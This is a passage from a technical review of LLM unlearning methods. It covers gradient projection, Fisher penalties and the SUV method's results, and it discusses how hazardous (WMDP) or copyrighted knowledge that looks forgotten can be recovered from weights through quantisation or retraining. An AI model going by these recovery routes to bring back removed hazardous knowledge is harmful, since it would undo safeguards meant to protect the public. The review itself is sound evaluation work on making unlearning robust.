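Projection constrains only the current step, so small curvature errors can accumulate with nothing to pull the parameters back. A penalty depends on how far the parameters have moved in total, but it does not control the path they take. *Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen et al., 2021) illustrates both weaknesses on a toy problem in which a model learns two tasks in sequence.

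With the penalty alone, the model temporarily forgot the first task before reaching a good solution for both, even though the penalty matched the first task's loss exactly. When the second task's loss had several minima, the model could settle in one where it had permanently forgotten the first task. With a soft projection, which slows movement in steep directions without blocking it, the model retained the first task at first but eventually drifted towards the best solution for the second task alone.

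Their combined method, natural continual learning (NCL), avoided both failures. In unlearning terms, its update is

Δθ = −γ[Λ⁻¹g_f + (θ − θ⁰)]

where γ is the learning rate, θ⁰ the original model and Λ an approximation of the retain curvature built from Fisher matrices. The first term favours flat directions, and the second pulls the model back towards θ⁰. The update stops where the forget gradient and a Fisher penalty balance, so NCL changes the route without changing the possible resting points.

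Fisher Removal, Gu and colleagues' method, uses a similar first term without the second, so nothing pulls the model back if it drifts.

Kao and colleagues also note that weight penalties in earlier work often needed rescaling by several orders of magnitude, although Bayes' rule should determine their strength. A combined method therefore still requires tuning λ.

The order of operations matters here too. The gradient of an EWC penalty is λF(θ − θ⁰). If F is close to the Hessian, F(θ − θ⁰) is approximately the change in the retain gradient since training began. For a model that started near a minimum of the retain loss, that change nearly equals the current retain gradient. Unconditionally projecting the forget and penalty gradients together would then remove most of the penalty gradient, so projection should apply to the forget gradient alone, with the penalty gradient added afterwards. For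 the same reason, a method that already trains on retain data gets much of the penalty's effect without adding one.

### SUV's training data

*SUV* describes an LLM unlearning method that uses both techniques and tests the effect of removing each. The method aims to stop a model from reciting books, rather than to remove its knowledge of them. *A note on copyright protection in the LLM era* explains the reasoning behind this, arguing that only recitation creates legal exposure. The method is intended for models with public weights, which users can run without any output filter.

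SUV builds its training data from each book as follows.

1. Move a window through the text five tokens at a time, taking 20 tokens as a prompt and the next 100 as the original continuation.
2. Sample a continuation from the model and compare it with the original.
3. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, add the passage to the forget set.
4. Ask the model to continue the same prompt in three randomly chosen genres, which gives a fluent substitute.
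5. Train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the substitute as the better answer and the original as the worse one.

Random sampling can miss a passage that the model recites only occasionally, but neighbouring windows overlap by 115 tokens, so most passages have several chances to be detected. The selection keeps the forget set small because models memorise only a few passages in a typical book.

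Training updates low-rank adapters on the attention matrices and leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. The retain set is 2,048 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers that contains little text resembling a novel.

### SUV's projection and penalty

SUV keeps a running average of the retain gradient, g_r, and applies the conditional projection rule to the DPO gradient. It then adds g_r to the result, so the projection component also trains the model on retain data. Xiao and colleagues also project before adding the retain gradient. SUV uses the Adam optimiser, which can disturb the orthogonality that projection creates.

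The Fisher component uses diagonal scores on both sets to calculate what *SUV* calls differential Fisher importance:

ΔF = max(F_forget − F_retain, ε)

Here ε is a small positive constant. Each weight then incurs the penalty

log(Δθ²/ΔF² + 1)

where Δθ is the change that the adapter makes to that weight in the full matrix. Measuring the change there avoids the zero Fisher scores of a freshly initialised adapter.

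A weight that matters much more for the forget set than for the retain set has a large ΔF, so moving it incurs little penalty. Other weights have a ΔF of ε, so even a small movement incurs a large penalty. The table shows how this differs from an EWC penalty based on retain scores alone.

| Forget score | Retain score | ΔF | EWC restraint | SUV restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | about 100 | Weak | Weak |
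| 0.01 | 100 | ε | Strong | Strong |
| 110 | 100 | 10 | Strong | Weak |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | ε | Weak | Strong |

The third row is a serious weakness, because a weight that matters greatly to retained data can move almost freely if it matters slightly more to the forget set. The fourth row could be an advantage. Holding such weights in place barely reduces forgetting, and it protects the low-curvature directions that arithmetic and rare facts depend on, which an EWC penalty leaves free to change.

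### A restraint that weakens with distance

Differentiating the penalty gives its pull towards the original value:

2Δθ/(ΔF² + Δθ²)

The pull rises until Δθ equals ΔF, where it reaches 1/ΔF, and then falls, whereas an EWC penalty's pull keeps growing with distance. The next table uses illustrative values to compare a protected weight (ΔF = 0.0001) with a forget-specific weight (ΔF = 0.01).

| Distance moved | Pull on protected weight | Pull on forget-specific weight | Ratio |
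|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,980 | 19.8 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 1.01 |

Near the starting point, the penalty restrains the two weights very differently, but once both have moved by 0.1, it restrains them almost equally. A steady push stronger than λ/ΔF, where λ is the penalty's coefficient, will carry a protected weight past the point where the restraint peaks, beyond which it steadily weakens. *SUV* justifies the logarithm as a safeguard against numerical overflow and very small gradients, but the logarithm also causes this loss of restraint.

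Because of the logarithm, the penalty is also smaller for concentrated changes. Moving one protected weight by 0.1 gives a penalty of 13.8, while moving 100 of them by 0.001 each gives 462. Concentration may help if the memorised text depends on a few weights, but a large change to a single weight is more likely to leave the region where the expansion of the retain loss is accurate.

The formula compares a distance with a squared gradient, which has different units, so its behaviour depends on arbitrary scaling. For example, summing the loss over 100 tokens instead of averaging it would multiply every Fisher score by 10,000, and the distance at which the pull peaks by the same factor, except for weights held at ε. The same change would only rescale an EWC penalty, which λ can correct.

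A further problem is that the model has memorised the forget set. *SUV* describes its scores as empirical Fisher scores, which shrink when the model is confident of the text. In the one-parameter model of token probability, a forget passage with p = 0.99 scores 0.0001 and retain text with p = 0.9 scores 0.01. The forget score minus the retain score is negative, so ΔF equals ε even though both predictions depend on the parameter in the same way. If this happens to most weights, the penalty becomes nearly uniform and the Fisher scores have little effect.

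### SUV-AS and SUV-TV

*SUV* combines its components in two ways. SUV-AS (adaptive scheduler) applies both in a single training run. Because the Fisher penalty can dominate, the scheduler multiplies the penalty's weight by 0.99 whenever the DPO loss falls and by 0.9 after a set number of steps without improvement, and never raises it. After 500 steps on which the loss fell, less than 1 per cent of the initial penalty strength would remain. The penalty's restraint therefore weakens over time as well as with distance, and late in training SUV-AS may rely almost entirely on projection and retain training.

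SUV-TV (task vector) trains two models separately from the same starting point, one with the Fisher penalty and one with projection. It then adds both parameter changes to the original model:

θ = θ⁰ + Δθ_Fisher + Δθ_projection

Both runs optimise the same DPO objective, so their weight changes probably point in similar directions, and their sum may be about twice as large as either one. If the two changes were identical, the linear effect would double and the curvature term would quadruple. The larger change should strengthen forgetting but could also undo some of the protection each run achieved alone.

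### The theoretical analysis

*SUV* makes three theoretical claims, but the argument for each assumes much of what it sets out to show.

The first is that the rise in retain loss is at most ½C|Δθ|², where C bounds the curvature. This requires the whole update to produce no linear term in the change in retain loss, but only the projection component is meant to remove that term, and the Fisher component may still move along the retain gradient. The bound also uses the same maximum curvature in every direction, so it would hold for a penalty with no Fisher weighting. To split |Δθ|² between the two components, the proof assumes that their updates are nearly orthogonal, which is unlikely when both come from the same forget objective.

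The second claim is that SUV-AS preserves utility better than SUV-TV. The proof assumes that SUV-TV has a larger linear term by a fixed amount, then compares upper bounds on the two losses, which does not establish that SUV-AS has the lower loss. The joint update in this argument also contains no Fisher term, and it adds the retain gradient to the parameters when it should subtract it.

The third claim is that SUV-TV forgets more. The proof represents joint training as the sum of the separate updates minus an interference term of at least a certain length. The proof's conclusion that this interference weakens forgetting does not follow from the term's length alone, because the interference could point in a direction that has no effect on forgetting or even strengthens it.

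### Results on 500 books

The main ablation uses Llama 3.1-8B and 500 famous, mostly copyrighted books. It measures overlap with the original text by the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L converts the LCS into a percentage that accounts for the length of the two texts. Both measures should be low, while scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, should stay high.

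| Version | Mean ROUGE-L | Mean LCS | Highest LCS | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 19.6 | 99 | 0.654 | 0.717 |
| DPO alone | 12.0 | 13.0 | 99 | 0.549 | 0.584 |
| Projection only | 9.0 | 14.1 | 99 | 0.650 | 0.720 |
| Fisher only | 9.9 | 15.4 | 99 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| SUV-AS | 11.9 | 13.3 | 95 | 0.653 | 0.705 |
| SUV-TV | 11.6 | 14.4 | 85 | 0.646 | 0.713 |

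DPO alone reduced MMLU by 0.106. Projection and the Fisher penalty each recovered about 95 per cent of this loss, so combining them could add little. SUV-AS recovered 99 per cent, but on CommonsenseQA it scored the same as the Fisher penalty alone and below projection alone. SUV-TV had the lowest MMLU of the four protected versions, as expected if adding two similar changes moves the model too far. The four versions differ by at most 0.007 on MMLU. With about 14,000 questions, the sampling error of a single MMLU score is about 0.004, and the published averages over three runs do not include a measure of spread.

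The case for combining the constraints is stronger when forgetting is also considered. The Fisher penalty alone achieved 63 per cent of the reduction in mean LCS that DPO achieved without protection, projection alone achieved 84 per cent, and SUV-AS achieved 95 per cent. SUV-AS therefore kept nearly all of DPO's forgetting and nearly all of the model's general ability. Mean ROUGE-L contradicts this, since projection alone had the lowest score and SUV-AS scored slightly above the original model. The disagreement is hard to explain because ROUGE-L is calculated from the LCS.

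Averages are also less informative than a count of high-overlap passages when the model recites only a small share of passages. SUV-TV reduced the number of passages with a ROUGE-L above 0.5 from 1,264 to 23. But its highest LCS was still 85 on continuations limited to 100 tokens, so at least one passage remained close to the original.

*SUV* cites a mean LCS above 39 without the Fisher penalty as evidence that both components are necessary. That figure does not appear in its results table, which gives 14.1 for the books and 306.1 for a second test on news articles. The text also gives a mean LCS of 15.38 for SUV-TV on the news articles, but the table gives 306.0. The published numbers therefore do not support the claim that forgetting breaks down without the Fisher penalty.

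The ablation cannot show why each component works. "Projection only" includes training on Alpaca, and no run adds the retain gradient to DPO without projecting. The Fisher penalty was also not tested with the same ΔF for every weight, which would show whether the scores matter or whether keeping the model close to its starting point is enough.

DPO alone did much less damage in the news test, which covered 500 CNN articles, reducing MMLU only from 0.654 to 0.646. SUV-AS scored 0.662, above the original model, but barely changed the mean LCS, from 334.9 to 334.6. SUV-TV reduced the mean LCS to 306.0 with an MMLU of 0.656. Mean ROUGE-L fell from 17.3 to 15.1 with SUV-AS and to 13.6 with SUV-TV, so SUV-TV forgot more on this dataset, as the theory predicts.

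The choice of forget objective may matter more than either constraint. On a subset of 50 books, DPO towards substitute text kept MMLU at 0.554 without using projection, a Fisher penalty or a retain set. Stable Sequential Unlearning, an earlier method for removing copyrighted books one after another, scored 0.245, no better than guessing.

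## Retained knowledge that the constraints miss

SUV computes its retain gradients and Fisher scores from 2,048 Alpaca instructions, which cover only a small part of what the model can do. Even when projection and a Fisher penalty work as designed, the model can lose abilities that nobody meant to remove. The retain set may contain no examples of an ability, or the ability may depend on the same directions in parameter space as the forget content. Small curvature errors may also add up over a long run.

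### Abilities outside the retain set

Suppose the three-parameter model also has an ability that no retain example uses, and the loss on that ability has gradient (0, 0, −2). The plain step moves the third parameter by −0.3, which raises this loss by 0.6 to first order. Projection against the average retain gradient moves the third parameter just as far, and the Fisher penalty with λ = 1 moves it almost as far, so neither reduces the harm much.

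Protection can increase the harm to an ability missing from the constraints, because it pushes the forgetting into directions that the constraints don't restrict. For example, projecting against the two retain gradients (4, 2, 0) and (−4, 2, 0) leaves only the third parameter free to move. This parameter has to move by 0.63 to match the plain step's forget progress of 1.9, which raises the loss on the missing ability by 1.27.

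In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) examined which retained knowledge suffers most when a model forgets particular people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 150 questions and answers about ten famous people, then tested it on three other sets of questions. The first set covered people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the targets' pages, and the second covered people in the same professions. The third used the same question forms as the forget set, such as "When was X born?", but asked about unrelated subjects. They tuned gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal training to similar levels of forgetting, but tested no projection or Fisher method.

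Scores fell most on questions of the same form. With gradient ascent, the combined score for answer quality fell by 51 per cent on these questions, compared with 42 per cent on linked people and 43 per cent on people in the same profession. The gap narrowed but remained when Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions. Unexpectedly, refusal training lowered the score on same-form questions by 77 per cent for people but by 86 to 91 per cent for companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. A retain set made up of similar people would miss this damage.

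The result is less clear on TOFU, where each test set had only 34 questions. Chang and Lee describe the same pattern there, but for three of the four methods, their published scores fell proportionally more on questions about other authors than on same-form questions. With gradient ascent, the falls were 42 and 35 per cent respectively.

They also used each set of questions about real people as the retain set during unlearning. The table shows their published scores with the ordinary loss on retain data, averaged over the four forget objectives.

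| Retain set in training | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| None | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.264 |
| Linked people | 0.355 | 0.363 | 0.300 |
| Same profession | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| Same form | 0.330 | 0.362 | 0.410 |

Same-form questions were the best retain set overall, although the model still lost nearly half its original score on them. Part of the gain may come from training on the test questions, because the paper describes no split between retain and test questions. The choice of retain set should matter at least as much for projection and Fisher scores, which use no other information about what to protect.

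### What an unchanged average can hide

An average score can stay almost level while scores in a few subjects fall sharply. Li and colleagues tested unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on the MMLU subjects closest to WMDP's hazardous topics. The table gives the scores in per cent, as reprinted by Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. SSD shrinks parameters selected by their Fisher scores.

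| Test | Original | RMU | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 50.2 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 35.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 46.5 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 38.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 35.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 52.0 |

RMU lowered the model's overall MMLU score by only one point, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, the four in the table would account for 0.9 of that one point. SSD damaged the model much more broadly and removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

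Some of the fall in virology accuracy may not be collateral damage. Thaker and colleagues point out that successful unlearning should lower accuracy on retain questions that depend on the forget data.

The closest evidence on projection is the RWKU experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which the model lost about two-thirds of its original score on neighbouring subjects even with projection.

Even a subject's own average can hide changes to individual answers. If a model answers 58 of 100 questions correctly both before and after unlearning, as many as 42 correct answers could have become wrong while the same number of wrong ones became right. Counting the answers that change from right to wrong would reveal this.

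An unlearned model can also answer the same question correctly in one prompt and incorrectly in another. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU, while RA² moves the model's internal representations of forget text towards those of nearby retain text.

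| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU alone | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

RMU and RMU-LAT appear nearly harmless when MMLU questions are asked alone, but accuracy falls close to chance when hazardous text comes first. In one example, models trained with either method could name the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when a preface about biosecurity came before the question. On Qwen3-8B, the RMU model scored 57.3 on MMLU when questions were asked alone and 44.5 when they followed a WMDP question. The original model scored 72.9 and 73.0.

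In an ablation, Ling and colleagues reversed RA²'s push so that it moved forget representations away from retained ones. The ordinary MMLU score rose slightly, from 56.6 to 57.1, and so missed a drop in accuracy after a WMDP question from 43.0 to 24.0.

The main comparison did not include projection or Fisher methods, but both could have the same weakness. A question's gradient generally changes when hazardous text precedes it, so protecting the question alone does not ensure that it is protected in the longer prompt.

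### Knowledge shared by the forget and retain sets

Some questions belong partly to both the forget set and the retain set. *RUBY* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon. If the model uses the same parameters to answer such questions as it does to answer hazardous ones, protecting the medical answer also protects some of the hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues conclude that methods which constrain updates assume the target knowledge can be cleanly isolated, and that this is only approximately true at scale.

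Several retain examples that are moderately related to the forget data can together block forgetting completely. If a retain gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the forget gradient, projecting against it removes a quarter of the forget progress. Four such gradients that are mutually perpendicular remove all of it. With a cosine of 0.1, it would take a hundred mutually perpendicular gradients to do the same.

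Retained questions with the same form as the forgotten ones most need protection, but protecting them may make forgetting harder. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that text with similar syntax to the forgotten content aligns with it in both representations and gradients. A retain set with many such questions therefore covers the likely damage better but leaves fewer update directions for forgetting.

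*BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between forgetting and retention while Llama-2-7B unlearned MUSE's news articles using NPO with a retain loss. The cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients was negative for most of the run. Gradient difference showed a similar pattern.

The benchmark by Hu and colleagues, which is also called BLUR but is unrelated to the method, tests overlap within a prompt by joining a forget question to a retain question and measuring how much of the original model's answer to the retain question remains. Hu and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO, versions of both with a KL term, and SCRUB, but no projection or Fisher method.

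After unlearning on WMDP with gradient ascent, 23.4 per cent of the original answer was preserved when the retain question stood alone and 5.6 per cent when a forget question accompanied it. With NPO and a KL term, 19.6 per cent was preserved for the retain question alone and 3.2 per cent with the forget question added. For gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the figures were 31.1 per cent alone and 14.2 per cent with the forget question.

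These figures probably overstate the damage caused by unlearning. Hu and colleagues always compare responses with the original model's answer to the question alone, and do not report how well the original model reproduces that answer in a combined prompt. In their published example, the original model words its explanation of Euler's theorem differently when a second question is present.

Changing a wrong answer option avoids much of this problem, because the correct answer stays the same. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget text. RMU's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance, while the original model generally did better with the new option. Hu and colleagues drew the replacement at random from a list of terms. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent, but NPO's fell only from 57.5 to 56.8.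 The weakness is much greater for RMU, which alters internal representations, than for NPO, which acts on output probabilities.

### Errors that add up over many steps

Even with complete coverage and no overlap, projection leaves the curvature term. Suppose training takes T steps, each changing the parameters by −ηu_t. If the retain gradient is measured only at the start and every step is perpendicular to it, the retain loss changes by

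½η² Σ_s Σ_t u_sᵀHu_t

The double sum has T terms in which s and t are the same step, and T(T − 1) cross terms between different steps. If all the steps point in the same direction, the cross terms are as large as the others and the total is T²e, where e is the curvature error of a single step. If the directions are unrelated, the cross terms cancel on average and the total is about Te.

The projected step in the three-parameter example, with u = (3, 0, 3), shows how large the difference can be.

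| Steps | Learning rate | Error of one step | Total, unrelated directions | Total, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000045 | 0.045 | 45 |

The first three rows have the same total step length. Smaller steps reduce the error if the step directions are unrelated, but not if they are the same. The run in the last row is ten times as long as the one above it, so the error grows tenfold if the directions are unrelated and a hundredfold if they are the same.

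Recomputing the retain gradient at every step prevents the worst case, because projection then blocks a repeat of any step in a steep direction. Each step adds only its own curvature error, so T steps with an error of e each add up to Te. Zhou and colleagues' one-step drift bound accumulates in the same way.

This calculation assumes an accurate retain gradient. If the retain set omits an ability, the linear error in that ability's loss has the same sign at every step, so the total depends on how far the parameters move and not on the number of steps. In the example, the missing ability's loss rises by 0.6 whether the model takes one step at a learning rate of 0.1 or 100 steps at 0.001. Random errors from small batches partly cancel. If the errors in those 100 steps were the same size but had random signs, their typical total would be 0.06.

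The calculation also suggests that an operator could diagnose the cause of damage by repeating a run with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps. If the retain gradient is fresh, damage from curvature should shrink, while damage from poor coverage should remain.

### Possible remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is a larger and more varied retain set. *Opt-Out* (2024) introduced a dataset for forgetting 20 real people that also covers 144 neighbouring people. It has 90,954 retain examples and 15,651 forget examples, a ratio of almost six to one. Storing a separate gradient for every retain example would take about 1.8 terabytes, even for an adapter with ten million parameters. *CURaTE* (2026) argues against using retain sets at all because collecting enough good data delays each deletion. It reports 6,594 retain examples across the four benchmarks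 in its experiments.

Small batches need less storage but cover less of the retained knowledge. GU takes its protected directions from a small retain batch. If one retain example in a thousand exercises some ability, a random batch of 32 will contain no such example 97 per cent of the time. Projection does not directly protect the ability during those steps, though training on the retain set can repair some of the damage.

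Choosing difficult examples makes better use of a limited retain set. Chang and Lee created their same-form questions by using GPT-4o to mask names and dates, grouping the forget questions by wording, generating new questions in the same form and checking that the model knew the answers. One could also rank candidate examples by the first-order harm that the next forget step would do to each, but this requires a gradient for every candidate and new rankings as the model changes. Neither approach can find an ability that no candidate covers.

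Training on mixed prompts might address the failures that appear only when forget and retain content occur together. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) reports an unlearning approach that remained effective with up to eight mixed questions in one prompt. Mixed prompts are difficult for projection because the retain answer's gradient may overlap heavily with the forget gradient.

Refreshing the protected directions limits accumulated errors but takes extra passes over the retain data. If the method refreshes them only every m steps and the steps in between share a direction, the total curvature error is mTe, which is m times the error from refreshing at every step. In the 100-step example, refreshing every ten steps would raise the total from 0.0045 to 0.045. Keeping all the old directions after each refresh would gradually use up the space available for forgetting.

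Relaxing a null-space threshold lets unlearning updates use more directions, but it also leaves retain inputs that depend weakly on those directions unprotected. On Phi-1.5B, relaxing the threshold reduced UUE's utility somewhat and barely improved forgetting. A looser threshold is therefore useful only if the added directions encode content to be forgotten.

Reisizadeh and colleagues reverse the priority, so retained knowledge bears the cost of any conflict. Their method keeps the forget gradient intact and projects the retain gradient to be perpendicular to it. With γ as the weight on the forget gradient, the update direction is

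u = γg_f + g_r − (g_f·g_r / |g_f|²) g_f

In the three-parameter example with γ = 1, forget progress stays at 1.9. The linear term is −0.18 and the curvature term is 0.56, so the retain loss rises by 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the plain step. But the method has no first-order protection: when the gradients conflict, the linear term raises the retain loss if γ|g_f||cos φ| exceeds |g_r| sin²φ, where φ is the angle between them. Putting forgetting ahead of retention makes sense when a failed deletion is worse than some loss of ability.

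*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (2026) proposes a two-phase method. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on retained examples that are less related to it. The second phase uses gradient projection to reduce the damage to retained examples that are closely related to the forget set. An operator must identify these related examples in advance.

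RA² also depends on coverage, although it acts on representations instead of gradients. With 512 stored retain representations instead of 5,000, its MMLU score was still 56.6, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0 to 37.7. The full version took about five minutes to train on Zephyr-7B, while RMU took just over a minute and a half.

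## Whether the forgotten knowledge is removed

Gradient projection and Fisher regularisation limit how much an update changes the model's behaviour on retained data, but they do not constrain how the model forgets. A model can therefore keep every protected ability and stop giving the forgotten answers while its weights still contain the information needed to produce them.

### Suppression and removal

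Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal using the example of the World Health Organization's founding date, 1948. If unlearning has removed this date, the weights should not differ predictably from those of a model that learned 1949 instead and then went through the same unlearning. Formally, removal means that the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Suppression leaves the information in the weights and only makes it harder to access.

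A tiny model of two facts shows the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it. Let the model's score for a fact be its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, equal to a₁b for the first fact and a₂b for the second. The parameters a₁ and a₂ store the facts, and b is a switch for the whole subject. With a₁ = a₂ = 4 and b = 1, both scores are 4. Setting b to 0 makes both scores 0, and so does setting a₁ and a₂ to 0. Only setting a₁ and a₂ to 0 removes the facts, because when b alone is 0, the signs of a₁ and a₂ still record which answers are right.

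Suppose a model's scores for two facts are a₁b and a₂b, where a₁ and a₂ are 4 and the shared switch b is 1. If the forget objective is the sum of the two scores, its gradient is 8 for b but only 1 for each of a₁ and a₂, so training mainly changes the switch. A single step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both scores from 4 to 0.78, while a₁ and a₂ fall only to 3.9. Retraining on the second fact alone until its score is 4 again brings b back to almost 1, which raises the first fact's score to about 3.9. If unlearning had set a₁ to 0, the first fact's score would have stayed at 0 during this retraining.

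If no retained example depends on a₁, a₂ or b, the retain gradient and the Fisher scores are zero for all three, so both techniques allow suppression as readily as removal.

Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text under standard conditions, which is the case SUV addresses. For hazardous knowledge, they require the unlearned model to be equivalent to one retrained without the data, because someone with access to the weights can try to recover whatever knowledge remains.

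### Why a constraint might help removal

Suppose a hundred retained facts also depend on the switch b. The average retain gradient then points almost entirely along b, so projection removes nearly all the movement in b and the forgetting has to happen in a₁ and a₂. Without projection, the step would lower b and damage the retained facts. Later training on ordinary data could repair that damage by raising b, which would also bring back the forgotten facts.

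Sondej and Yang (2025) make this argument for language models in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They found that an update to unlearn the capital of France also weakened the model's knowledge of the capital of Spain, 84 per cent as strongly as it weakened the target fact. Much of the update must therefore act on something the two facts share, such as how the model handles the word "capital". Training on other capitals can restore that shared part, and so restore the model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France.

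The same reasoning implies that a good constraint allows stronger forgetting for the same loss of utility. GRU's results at equal utility fit this, though they include no recovery test. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report from Sondej's group, adds that preventing damage is easier than repairing it, because compute-intensive pretraining has already tuned the weights closely and a retain set does not reveal everything that unlearning has broken. The group found that projecting against the average retain gradient, as A-GEM does, helped against relearning, but not enough. It worked better to allow only weight changes for which the forget and retain gradients had the same sign. Sondej and Yang's explanation is that the retain gradient never exactly matches the actual damage, so some damage passes through the filter.

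### Recovery after quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that quantisation can undo unlearning. On MUSE, models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. The table gives scores for the Harry Potter novels before and after rounding.

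| Method | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
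| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |

NPO with a retain loss looks best at full precision, where the model has almost no verbatim recall and retains more knowledge than the other unlearned models. After quantisation, it reproduces about three-quarters as much of the novels' text as the quantised original does. The model unlearned with gradient ascent alone recovers none of the text, but only because it has collapsed. Quantisation also restores some of the knowledge that unlearning should have left intact. For instance, it raises the retain score after gradient ascent with a KL term to about the quantised original's level, as expected if rounding cancels much of the update.

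In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, the gap between neighbouring values is 1/8 of the largest weight in a block at 4 bits and 1/128 at 8 bits. If the largest weight is 200, the gaps are 25 and about 1.6. When weights are spread evenly between these values, a change of 0.5 moves about 2 per cent of them to a different 4-bit value and 32 per cent to a different 8-bit value. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect on unlearning in the experiments.

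Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the small learning rates and retain terms that unlearning methods use to preserve utility, since both keep the weights close to their original values. They did not test gradient projection. Projecting against a single gradient removes one direction out of billions, which usually shortens a step very little, so it should not make the problem much worse. A strong Fisher penalty is more likely to, because it limits how far the weights with high Fisher scores can move.

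Larger updates are less likely to be erased by rounding, but they do more damage to the model. Zhang and colleagues propose raising the learning rate and updating only the modules with large forget gradients. With NPO and a retain loss, this cut verbatim recall after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0.0, but knowledge of the retain set fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient difference, the model's scores for truthfulness and factual recall fell almost to zero. A constraint that prevented this damage might make larger updates practical, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

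### Recovery after training on other facts

Deeb and Roger's test distinguishes recovering a fact from teaching it again. They unlearned a collection of independent facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and measured accuracy on the rest. Because none of the facts can be inferred from the others, any recovery in accuracy on the rest means that the model still held them. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5 per cent.

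After the same retraining, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on facts it had learned in pretraining returned to at least 88 per cent of its original level. This ratio includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, a model that had forgotten all the answers would still score about 25 per cent by guessing, a ratio of 42 per cent. A ratio of 88 per cent would then mean that 79 per cent of the above-chance accuracy had returned.

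The retain term does not seem to have caused the failure. In a test on the dates of historical events, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. Retraining often restored accuracy even when unlearning used no retain loss. These results are evidence against the idea that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of removing it mainly because the method also protects utility.

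Results differed for randomly generated birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. The ratio stayed below 35 per cent for gradient difference and wrong-answer training, though it was high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so much of the apparent recovery may have been guessing. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can overstate how well unlearning lasts. TOFU models learn about fictitious authors by fine-tuning, so the warning applies to much of the evidence for projection, including the TOFU scores for GU and COP.

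A model can also pass this test without having lost the facts. If it hid each fact separately, retraining on some would not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide particular birthdays while still answering questions about others from the same set. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent, so the test detected the hidden knowledge in that example, but they note that natural cases may differ.

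### CIR

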